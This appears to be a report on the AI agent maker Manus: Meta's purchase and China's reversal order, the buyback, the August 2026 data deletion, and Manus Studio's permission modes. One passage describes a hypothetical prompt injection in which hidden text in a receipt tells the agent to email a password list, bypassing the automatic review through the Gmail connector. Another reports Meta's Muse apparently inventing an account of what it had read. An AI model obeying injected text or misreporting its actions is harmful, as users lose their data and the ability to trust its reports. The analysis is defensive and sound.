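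## Meta's purchase, China's order and the separation

Manus released My Computer on 16 March 2026, eleven weeks into the roughly eight months that Meta owned the company. The Chinese government was already reviewing Meta's purchase, and six weeks after the release it ordered the companies to undo it.

### The move to Singapore

Manus had links to China through its corporate history as well as its founders' nationality. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, traces these links to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal, engineers there developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao Hong still owned 28% of the company in early 2025. A separate Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. Google's app store lists it as the developer of Manus.

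In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury Department reportedly began to examine the deal, as Gordon recounts in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026). That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese offices. The move let it avoid both the American rules and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad, as Crellin explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

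Gordon adds that a Singaporean company might get advanced Nvidia chips more easily. This probably mattered less to Manus than access to other companies' models, which Zhang Tao had given as a reason for the move.

### What Meta bought and what it promised

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. Neither company disclosed the price, which most press reports put between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed in about ten days.

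Manus promised customers that it would keep selling its own subscription and stay in Singapore. Xiao, the chief executive, said the sale would give the company a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Meta planned to put Manus' agents into its consumer and business products, including the Meta AI assistant. A Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus and that it would stop operating in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

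That statement addressed American worries about Chinese influence. It probably raised concerns in Beijing, because it meant Chinese investors would give up their entire stake in a company that state media had celebrated as one of the country's great AI successes.

### Manus inside Meta

Meta first used Manus in advertising. From 17 February 2026, some advertisers saw prompts for the agent in Ads Manager, Meta's tool for running campaigns. By 21 February, Manus had its own entry in the menu, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Advertisers could use it to build reports, research audiences and analyse campaigns. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Meta also built Manus' technology into products such as Instagram. Manus employees moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and some received Meta corporate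 accounts.

My Computer was less closely tied to Meta's business. Manus released it under the Manus name and in the Manus app, although the connectors for Meta's advertising products came out in the same week. Manus could evidently still work with Meta's competitors, since in February it had launched its chat agents on Telegram, a rival of Meta's WhatsApp (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

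Some customers left anyway. Seth Dobrin, chief executive of Arya Labs, told CNBC that Manus had been his favourite AI platform but that he was giving it up because of its new owner. *Sorry Mark Zuckerberg, customers of the company with Chinese roots* (telecomlive.in) quotes him criticising Meta's data practices and "how they essentially weaponize people's personal data against them". It names no other departing customer, and there is no public count of how many others left.

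The objection is stronger for My Computer than for the cloud agent, because authorising a folder gives the agent continuing access to whatever is in it, rather than to a single file the customer chose to upload. But there is no public evidence that Meta looked at anyone's files. Bloomberg reported sharing in the other direction, with Meta giving Manus some of its own tools and data after the deal. It is unknown whether Meta's staff could open customers' tasks.

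### From a ministry statement to a one-line order

China's Ministry of Commerce first commented on the purchase on 8 January 2026. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the government supported cross-border business but that companies had to follow Chinese law. The ministry would assess the purchase under the rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the full statement and cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. The newsletter said at the time that Beijing might decide not to penalise Manus, since the company seemed to have left China completely.

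In March the authorities summoned Xiao and Yichao Ji, two of the company's three founders, to Beijing for questioning. According to press accounts, the two men then could not leave China, but the accounts differ on the form of the restriction. Gordon, citing the Financial Times, writes that the government barred them from leaving. The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance and not a formal exit ban, according to the Chambers analysis. The Ministry of Commerce said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The Journal's report appeared on 26 March, ten days after the release of My Computer, so the company launched the product at about the time the two founders were unable to leave China.

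The order came on 27 April from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Its office for reviewing foreign investment had decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons and, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports, did not name Meta.

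Meta's purchase of Manus had closed four months before China ordered it reversed, though many headlines said China had "blocked" it, which suggests a deal still waiting for approval. The law firm O'Melveny considers this the first time China had used its investment-review rules to reverse a completed deal (*China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus*, 2026).

### How Chinese rules applied to a Singapore company

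The rules are the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign buyers must notify the government before they take control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. A buyer has control if it holds more than half of the shares, or a smaller stake that gives it strong influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

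A review can take 15 business days, then another 30 and, in the hardest cases, another 60 or more. The government can approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If a prohibited deal has already been completed, the government can make the buyer give up the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. The government can also require a review of a deal that nobody reported to it.

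Applying this to Manus took some legal work, because on paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The order does not explain the reasoning. The lawyer writing for Chambers reconstructs it like this:

1. Engineers developed Manus in China, and a Beijing company employed them. This gives the Chinese government a territorial link.
2. The move to Singapore changed the legal owner, but the product, technology and team remained largely the same. The order therefore refers to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company.
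3. Chinese law covers investment that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Buying the Singapore company could count as an indirect investment in the Chinese project.
4. The purchase gave Meta control of that project, so the government could review it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "project", and the order does not specify which people, code or assets the project includes. Manus had closed its Chinese offices by the time of the sale, so the government was relying mostly on the business's Chinese origins. The lawyer concedes that nobody can tell in advance how strong such a connection has to be.

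Export controls mattered less than the January statement suggested. PPC Land writes that the regulator found a breach of China's technology export rules, but the published order contains no such finding. China's list of controlled technologies includes AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. That entry probably does not cover an agent built for customers abroad.

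Even a clear breach of the export or data rules would not have been enough to reverse the sale, because those rules, according to O'Melveny, give the government no power over who owns a company. The government could have used competition law to reverse it, but that would have required a longer investigation, evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. A security review requires none of these, and the parties cannot appeal the result.

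### Beijing's case, Meta's case and what analysts thought

Beijing never published its reasons, so the only sources for its case are the January statement and sympathetic commentators. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad, and pointed to intensifying international competition in AI. The lawyer writing for Chambers makes a more detailed economic argument that Chinese startups benefit from the country's data, engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity, and that if the successful ones then move abroad and sell themselves to American companies, China loses them just as they become valuable.

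Zhou thinks officials also worried about Chinese technology and data leaving the country. The concern about data doesn't fit Manus well, because it sold mainly to customers outside China and had shelved its Chinese version. The loss of the team is a more convincing concern, because most of Manus' value lay in the people who built the software around other companies' models. But those people had already moved to Singapore, and the order did not require them to return.

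Meta said only that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". Meta's natural defence would have been that Manus' headquarters, staff and customers were all outside China when it bought the company. But Meta chose not to fight the order, according to The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus*. It would have had little chance of winning, because it had no right of appeal and two of Manus' founders were in China.

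Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China views AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". Gordon doubts that Manus itself was especially strategic. He suggests that Beijing wanted to discourage "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company moves to Singapore to escape scrutiny at home or in the United States. Gordon's explanation fits the facts better. Manus ran on American models, so its technology was unlikely to be a national security asset, and its move was unusually visible, so others might have copied it.

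Chinese AI founders who stay in China have little access to American money and chips, but the order shows that if they leave, Beijing may stop them from selling the company later. Gordon expects some to set up abroad from the beginning.

The United States has used its own rules in a similar way. In 2020 it ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, on the basis of a purchase ByteDance had made in 2017. The main difference, as the Chambers analysis points out, is the procedure. American authorities published their reasons for acting against TikTok, and the company could challenge a later law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost. China's order to Meta was one sentence long, and Meta could not challenge it in a Chinese court.

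### Separation and buyback

Undoing the deal was complicated because Manus' staff already worked in Meta's offices and the previous investors had received their money. The companies began by separating their data. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus for internal projects. PPC Land, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta described this internally as "sunsetting" Manus. Customers could still connect the agent to Ads Manager and Instagram.

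Manus' founders had been seeking about $1 billion from outside investors towards a $2 billion buyback. They considered turning the company into a Chinese joint venture and later listing it in Hong Kong. Li reported in *Tencent seeks control of Manus* (2026) that by July, Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, was in talks to lead the buyback and become the largest shareholder.

In August, Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that a group of former investors, including Tencent and the Chinese venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, had bought Manus back for $2 billion. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part, and Tencent acquired its former stake. These details come from one unnamed person close to Manus, but Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG appear as existing investors in the company's next funding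 round.

The review rules call for a return to the situation before the investment, but Manus ended up with different owners. Its largest shareholder before the investment was American, and its new largest shareholder was Chinese. The main buyers were Chinese, although Meta had promised eight months earlier that no Chinese ownership would remain.

Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, and the company said its founders would continue to lead it. On 8 October it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. According to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026), the company did not disclose its valuation. Bloomberg had reported in September that the round would probably value Manus at $4 billion, as Deutscher notes in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+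 at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

If that figure is right, Manus was worth twice as much in October as its old investors had paid in August. Investors evidently thought it could do well without Meta, which had meanwhile built its own agent app, Muse.

### The data deletion of August 2026

Because of the separation, Manus planned to delete the work that "certain users" had created since 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's purchase. On 11 August, *A Note to Our Users* (2026) gave them twelve days to back it up. The deletion would run through 23 and 24 August, Singapore time.

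Manus said it had to do this to meet "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. It also said there had been no security breach. Its help pages refer to "affected regions", so a user's location evidently mattered. Users could check in the app whether they were affected, and those who were not could carry on as normal.

How much an affected user lost depended mainly on when they had opened their account. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) sorts personal accounts into three types:

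| Type | Account | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opened before the purchase, with no active paid plan or one that began before the purchase | Tasks created or updated since the purchase, and connectors |
| B | Opened before the purchase, with an active paid plan that began later | The same, and the subscription |
| C | Opened after the purchase, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | The whole account and everything in it |

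My Computer launched in March, so every local task an affected user had run fell within these dates. Anyone in an affected region who had joined Manus to try My Computer had a type C account and lost all of it. So did long-standing customers who had changed their email address in the spring.

Manus cancelled the newer subscriptions with partial refunds and gave those customers free access until the deletion began. Customers with older subscriptions received a month's worth of extra credits.

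### Backing up and restoring an account

All affected users could download a task data package containing their tasks, the files Manus had generated and some settings. The package could be tens of gigabytes, and Manus split it into parts of up to 4 GB. Type C users also needed a small account package, without which they could not restore anything else. The backup guide in Manus' *Service Change Overview* warned users not to rename or move the files, since that might make them unusable.

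Each backup was a snapshot, so users had to make another one to save later work. People who signed in only through Facebook had to add another login method first. In a team, only the owner could make a backup. Other members could export a readable copy of their tasks, but Manus could not restore anything from it.

The backup tool closed at 7:59 a.m. on 23 August in Singapore, which was the evening of 22 August in New York, though The Next Web told readers they had until 24 August. A type C user who missed the deadline would receive the account package by email automatically, but not the task data.

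Affected users were then locked out for two days, and Manus suspended customer support for everybody during the lockout. Websites that affected users had built with Manus went offline until their owners restored the data.

Restoration opened on 25 August and has no deadline, but each user can restore only once. Type C users must restore the account before the tasks. According to the restoration guide in Manus' *Service Change Overview*, restoration also brings back connectors, but users have to turn them back on manually.

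Manus has not explained, beyond its reference to regulations, why it would delete users' data and then invite them to upload it again. One possible reason is that the newly independent company could not keep records it had collected under Meta but could accept them from the users themselves. The cut-off date fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### What the notices left out about local files

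Neither Manus' announcement nor its guides to the deletion mention My Computer, authorised folders or the files on a user's disk. The words "local folder" appear only in advice to check that a downloaded backup has arrived.

The deletion applied to data that Manus held, so files on users' own computers were almost certainly safe. Invoices that the agent had renamed for an accountant in April would have kept their new names, but Manus's copy of any text the agent had read from them would have disappeared with the rest of the task. Emails sent through Gmail would have remained there.

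It is less clear what happened to folder permissions. Type C users lost the account their permissions belonged to, so they probably had to authorise their folders again unless the backup included those settings. The guides do not cover folder permissions for the other types. My Computer depends on Manus' cloud, so an affected user's scheduled local jobs would also have stopped during the two-day lockout.

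### What a new owner means for someone with a connected folder

A person who authorised a folder on 16 March gave a company owned by Meta access to it. By September, Tencent was the company's largest shareholder. In August, Manus told unaffected users they did not need to do anything, so the change gave them no particular reason to reconsider what the agent could open.

Any standing permission has this drawback. Customers choose an agent partly because they trust the company behind it, but a new owner can change the privacy terms, the model suppliers or the future of the product while the permission stays in place. Customers also trust different owners. Dobrin left because of Meta, while another customer might accept Meta and object to Tencent.

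Manus says it stores its data in the United States and Singapore, but where the data is stored does not determine who can put pressure on the company. The Chinese government forced the sale of Manus even though it is based in Singapore, and kept two of its founders from leaving China. There is no evidence that the government has asked for customers' data, or that Tencent's shares give it access to any. Someone with confidential client files might still reasonably keep them out of folders that My Computer is authorised to use, because the government could try to obtain them.

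A change of owner is a good time to remove folders the agent no longer needs and switch off unused connectors. Removing a folder does not erase what the agent has already read, because that text is part of earlier tasks. To erase it, users need to delete those tasks too.

It also helps to save finished work outside Manus. After the August deletion, affected users still had any spreadsheets saved on their own disks, but needed a backup for those left in cloud tasks. OpenClaw users face less risk because the software and its records are on a machine they control, and no company can close their account. They still depend on a model supplier, which can change its terms without a change of owner, as Anthropic did with its restrictions in March.

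## Manus Studio: the desktop agent since September 2026

Manus released version 2.0 of its desktop app on 28 September 2026, four weeks after the company became independent again, and renamed the app Manus Studio. My Computer is still the core of the app. As in March, a model in the cloud plans the work and the commands run on the user's machine. Manus has replaced the approval rules it used in spring with three permission modes, and the agent can now operate programs through the screen.

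Users can also edit the agent's work in the app. Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's posts, describes upgrades for documents, spreadsheets, slides and code, and new editors for video and games. To try the video editor, a Manus employee gave the agent 125 clips from a trip, almost two hours of footage on an external drive. The agent transcribed the clips, sampled frames from each and eventually cut the material to 10 minutes 50 seconds. The employee didn't have to upload the footage by hand, though the transcripts and frames probably went to the cloud for the model to choose scenes.

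Version 2.0 is for customers outside China. Manus is forming a team to build a product for the Chinese market, according to 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026). In October, Manus launched a Team Plan for businesses and announced a partnership with the phone maker OPPO. As of 23 November, the newest product post on Manus' blog was dated 30 October. The permission rules below come from the company's November documentation.

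### The three permission modes

To start a local task, the user turns on "Work locally" in the chat box and chooses a folder as the task's workspace. The permission mode determines which local actions need approval. Manus lists four such actions for two of the modes, "Ask for approval" and "Approve for me": using the network, changing files outside the workspace, switching the task to another working folder, and running a single command with full access.

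| What a local command does | Ask for approval | Approve for me (default) | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a file in the workspace | Runs, though Manus' FAQ promises a prompt | Runs | Runs |
| Changes a file outside the workspace | Needs the user's approval | Goes to an automatic review | Runs |
| Uses the network | Needs the user's approval | Goes to an automatic review | Runs |
| Reads a file elsewhere on the computer | Runs if the user's account can open the file, though the FAQ promises a prompt | Runs if the user's account can open the file | Runs if the user's account can open the file |

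Manus contradicts itself about Ask for approval. According to its main text, the agent asks only before the four listed actions, but according to its FAQ, this mode "asks before every local action". OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app has a mode with the same name, which works the way Manus' main text describes. The agent can edit files in the workspace and run routine commands without asking, but asks before going online or beyond the workspace. But Manus recommends its mode for private files, which makes more sense if the FAQ is right. Users can find out by asking the agent to rename a file in a test folder.

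The new rules are clearer than the spring rule about "sensitive commands", a term Manus never defined. Users can easily understand a limit based on a folder, and Manus now also states that commands cannot change anything outside that folder without approval. It does not explain how it enforces this. On Windows, however, the two approval modes need a one-time setup for which Windows asks the user's permission, so the operating system probably enforces the limit. That would be much more reliable than an instruction to the model.

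The mode a user picks when starting a task becomes the default for new tasks, so it is easy to leave the app in the wrong mode. Someone who chooses Full access to build an app on Monday will start Tuesday's task in Full access too, even if it involves bank statements. A change made during a task applies only to that task, so it's safer to start in an approval mode and switch later if necessary.

### A test with tax papers

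Suppose a freelance designer has a folder with 60 receipts, a year of bank statements and three invoices in euros. The designer asks Manus to rename the receipts, total the expenses by category, convert the invoices to dollars, find a missing receipt for a laptop and email a summary to an accountant. In the default mode, the task might go like this:

1. The agent reads the papers. This needs no approval, and whatever it reads becomes part of a task that Manus plans in the cloud. That could include account numbers and the names of clients.
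2. It renames the receipts and creates a spreadsheet. Both changes are inside the workspace, so they need no approval. The agent could still overwrite a receipt or put it in the wrong category.
3. It runs a script that downloads exchange rates. The script uses the network, so the automatic review has to approve it.
4. It searches the rest of the computer for the laptop receipt. Commands can read files outside the workspace without approval, so the agent might open a medical bill or a list of passwords along the way.
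5. It finds the receipt in the Downloads folder and moves it. This changes a folder outside the workspace and needs approval. Copying the receipt would leave the original alone, so it probably would not.
6. It emails the summary through the Gmail connector. The email leaves from Manus' cloud, so this does not appear to count as a local action.

The approval modes are much better at preventing unwanted changes to the designer's files than at keeping the contents private. The planning happens in the cloud, so Manus receives everything the agent reads, even if the designer refuses every network request.

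The last step could also let an attacker get around the rule. Suppose one of the receipts contains hidden text telling the agent to find a list of passwords and email it to a stranger. The agent can read the list without approval. If it then tries to upload the list with a local command, the automatic review should stop it, but the Gmail connector might send the same text from the cloud. Manus may check emails separately, but its Studio documentation doesn't describe such a check. The designer can avoid the problem by switching off Gmail for this task and sending the summary by hand.

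If a feature does not work locally, Manus may temporarily move the task to the cloud and label it "Switched to Cloud · Temporary". The documentation does not specify which files move with the task.

On a Mac, the operating system protects some private data in every mode. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a test prompted by a dispute over Muse, Meta's new agent. Reece, a software developer, added code to a Mac app that tried to open the Messages database. macOS refused because the app did not have Full Disk Access. When the app tried to go through the Terminal instead, macOS showed a prompt. Manus' commands should face the same restrictions unless the user has granted Manus Full Disk Access. Ordinary documents have less protection. macOS may ask for confirmation the first time Manus uses a folder, but after that Manus can probably read it freely.

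Manus recommends using the smallest folder the task needs and asking for a list of changes before the agent makes them. If the designer copies only the receipts into a new folder, the agent is less likely to open the bank statements, but it still can. A separate user account on the computer would give better protection, because the agent's commands can read only what the account they run under can open.

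### What the automatic review does

In Approve for me, the review checks each local action that needs approval. It approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks high-risk ones and leaves some decisions to the user. If the review cannot finish, Manus does not run the action. This is safer, but an overnight job may stop halfway, perhaps with only half the files moved to a new folder.

The review covers only actions that need approval. In the tax example, it would cover the exchange-rate script and the move from Downloads, but not the search through the designer's other files.

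Manus' example of a high-risk action is sending private keys to the internet. This should be fairly easy to catch, because private keys usually have a recognisable format and there is rarely a good reason to upload one. A tax return is harder to judge, because uploading it to an accountant's website looks much like uploading it to a thief's unless the review has information about which website the accountant uses.

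Manus does not state in its documentation how often the review lets a dangerous action through or blocks a safe one, which users would need to know to judge it. Manus also does not name the model behind the review. If the review did as well as Anthropic's checker for Claude Code did in Anthropic's own experiment, it would still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance in a long task. If the review wrongly blocked 2% of safe actions, a task that needed ten reviews would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

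OpenAI also offers an automatic review, but users have to enable it in the settings, where OpenAI warns that it "can make mistakes". OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, whereas Manus recommends its automatic review. Manus' choice is defensible, since people approve nearly everything when an app asks too often. But Manus has given customers no figures to show that its review does better than they would.

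### Using programs through the screen

At launch, My Computer could not use a bookkeeping program that produced reports only from a menu. Manus added computer use in version 2.0, which should let the agent use such a program. The agent looks at the program's window, then clicks and types in it. It works in a separate area of the screen, so the user can do something else at the same time.

When the agent first tries to use a program, the user chooses whether to allow it. The options "Always allow" and "Never" apply to all agents on the computer, so choosing "Always allow" for a bookkeeping program during one task also allows it in later tasks. The user can change these choices in the settings. On a Mac, Manus may also need permission to record the screen.

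The model needs images of the window to determine where to click, so those images almost certainly go to the cloud. If the bookkeeping program opens with a list of all the designer's clients, Manus receives the whole list even if the task concerns only one of them. Manus also doesn't explain how the workspace limit applies to programs the agent operates this way. A bookkeeping program can normally save or delete files anywhere its user can, and the agent might be able to do the same through the program's menus.

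### Controlling the computer from a phone

In March, users could already send tasks from a phone to a home computer. With Remote Control, they can also watch the desktop live and give instructions by voice or text. In Manus' example, someone in a taxi needs a presentation from their home computer. The agent finds the latest version and sends it, and can convert it to a PDF on request.

The user first has to authorise the phone. The computer shows the phone's name and a verification code, which the user should check before accepting. Both devices must use the same Manus account, and Remote Control works only in the phone app, not in a mobile browser.

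An authorised phone can view the screen and control the computer, so someone who steals the phone might be able to do the same if it is unlocked. The owner should immediately remove a lost phone from Studio's list of authorised devices. The user can end a session by pressing a keyboard shortcut that locks the computer.

### Automations and users' own model keys

Scheduled Tasks could start only at a set time. Their replacement, Automations, can also start when something happens in a connected service, such as a new email, a Slack message, a calendar event or a change in an advertisement's performance. The designer could have Manus collect every receipt that arrives by email, which would leave much less to sort at the end of the year.

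This also means that anyone who knows the designer's email address could start the automation by sending a message, which the agent would then read. With an ordinary task, an attacker has to wait for the user to ask the agent to open something. If the automation works on local files, the limits on changes and network access still apply in the approval modes.

On 29 September Manus introduced Flex, which lets users connect an API key from a supported model provider. They choose a main model and a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work the model does on a problem. The first partners, according to Releasebot, were OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, which give access to many models, and users can also connect keys from some large model developers. The provider bills the user for the model, while Manus still charges credits for other services a task uses.

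Before Flex, customers did not know which company's model would read their files. Now they can choose the provider, or pick a model that does well in prompt-injection tests. But Manus still runs the system that plans the work, so the designer's tax papers would pass through both Manus and the provider.

### Why an always-on cloud machine came back

In March, Manus suggested that customers turn an unused Mac mini into an always-available assistant. On 30 April, it began renting out Cloud Computers, permanent virtual machines in a data centre. Manus' *Introducing Cloud Computer* recommends them for bots and other programs that must keep running when a laptop goes to sleep.

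Manus' ordinary cloud sandbox did not solve this either, because it sleeps when idle and each new task starts in an empty one. On a Cloud Computer, files and installed programs remain between tasks. Version 2.0 created more demand for such a machine, because an email can trigger an automation at any hour and a multiplayer game made with the new game editor needs a server that every player can reach.

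| | Cloud sandbox | Manus Studio | Cloud Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Temporary virtual machine | The user's Mac or PC | Permanent virtual machine |
| Access to files on the user's disk | Only what the user uploads | Yes | None |
| Mac and Windows programs | No | Yes | No |
| Works while the user's computer is off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suitable job | Writing a report | Sorting tax papers | Running a chat bot |

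Manus' *Understanding Cloud Computer Plans and Billing* lists three plans at $10, $30 and $50 a month, with 1, 4 and 8 GB of memory respectively. All three have two virtual processors. The blog post *Manus is renting cloud computers to its own AI agent* adds that they include 3, 10 and 25 GB of outgoing traffic. At 2 MB per page view, 3 GB would cover about 1,500 views, which might be enough for a private tool but not for a popular website. If a customer stops paying, Manus shuts the machine down and deletes its files, but anything the agent has already delivered in the chat remains.

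The same post calls the Cloud Computer "a paid version of OpenClaw". The description is fair for setup, but OpenClaw users who rent a server keep control of the server and its records.

The Cloud Computer is safer than Studio in one respect. It cannot access files on the user's own computer, so a faulty command on the cloud machine can't delete them. It has no graphical desktop, so the agent can use it only through the command line. The designer could use both products, with the cloud machine collecting receipts from email all year and Studio sorting them with the other tax papers in spring.

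### Cue and Muse

Along with version 2.0, Manus released Cue, a separate app for personal agents. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can take a call for the user and leave a summary, or pay for something within a budget the user has set. Several agents can share a group chat and divide up a job. In Manus' example, one looks for venues for an event in New York, another makes a shortlist and a third drafts the presentation. At launch, Cue was free but required an invitation code, and Apple had not yet approved the iPhone version.

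Xiao Hong explained the idea a day later in a long post on a Chinese social network. Xiao suggested that people could perhaps think of something as a "person" if it has enough intelligence and its own phone number, email, means of payment and computer, according to 字母榜's *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了* (2026).

Meta released Muse on 8 September, one week after Manus left the company. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse connects to a person's existing accounts, including email, calendar, financial and health apps. It was available at first to adults in the United States, who could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

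| | Cue | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the agent uses | Its own email address, phone number and wallet | The user's existing accounts |
| Where it works | A separate computer for each agent | A virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud, and the user's Mac |
| Availability | By invitation at launch | United States, Canada and United Kingdom by late November |

Suppose the designer wants an agent to send last year's tax return to the accountant. Muse could search the designer's mailbox for the return, find the accountant's address in an old message and write from the designer's own account. A Cue agent would start with an empty mailbox, so the designer would have to give it the document and the address. The accountant would then receive confidential papers from an unfamiliar sender.

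Cue's design is safer if something goes wrong. An attacker who tricks a Cue agent can misuse its mailbox and spend what is left of its budget, while one who tricks Muse might reach years of the designer's correspondence. Cue loses some of this advantage if the user forwards it private documents or links it to other services, which many people would do to make it more useful.

Meta tries to contain the risk with a second agent, Sentinel. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta separates the two at the system level. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that nothing Muse does reaches the internet "unless the Sentinel approves it". Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. In Manus' Full access mode, however, local commands can use the network without review. The comparison is imperfect because Sentinel guards a virtual machine that Meta controls, while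 Manus has to work on computers full of third-party software.

Muse initially ran in a virtual machine. On 18 September, ten days after its release, Meta brought it to the Mac, where it can work with files, messages, notes and mail in their own apps. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reports. In one, the journalist Jason Aten said that Muse had asked about a private conversation in Messages without having access to it. Muse replied that it had seen only notification previews. Meta disputed that the agent had read the messages without permission.

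Reece thinks Meta is probably right, since macOS blocks such access unless the user allows it, but also thinks Muse made up its explanation about the notifications. Manus' account of what it has read may also be wrong, so the designer shouldn't rely on asking it afterwards whether it opened the password list.

Meta can also reach far more people than Manus. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 22 October. That is a lot for six weeks, though not all of them may be regular users. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported the British launch on 24 November.

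### OpenClaw and Perplexity in late 2026

Zapier's *Manus Integrations* lists OpenClaw, under its foundation's name, alongside Manus, Muse and agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenClaw and Manus face many more competitors than they did in March.

Manus has added several features that people liked in OpenClaw. Customers can use their own model key, rent an always-on server, and have work start automatically when an email arrives. The main remaining difference is control, since Manus customers still need the company's cloud for every task. In return, they get an app with a folder limit on by default.

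Perplexity's Personal Computer, which began reaching Max subscribers in April, has the design closest to Manus Studio's. Its price in March was $200 a month, compared with $30 for a $20 Manus subscription plus the cheapest Cloud Computer, though heavy Manus users would have to buy more credits.
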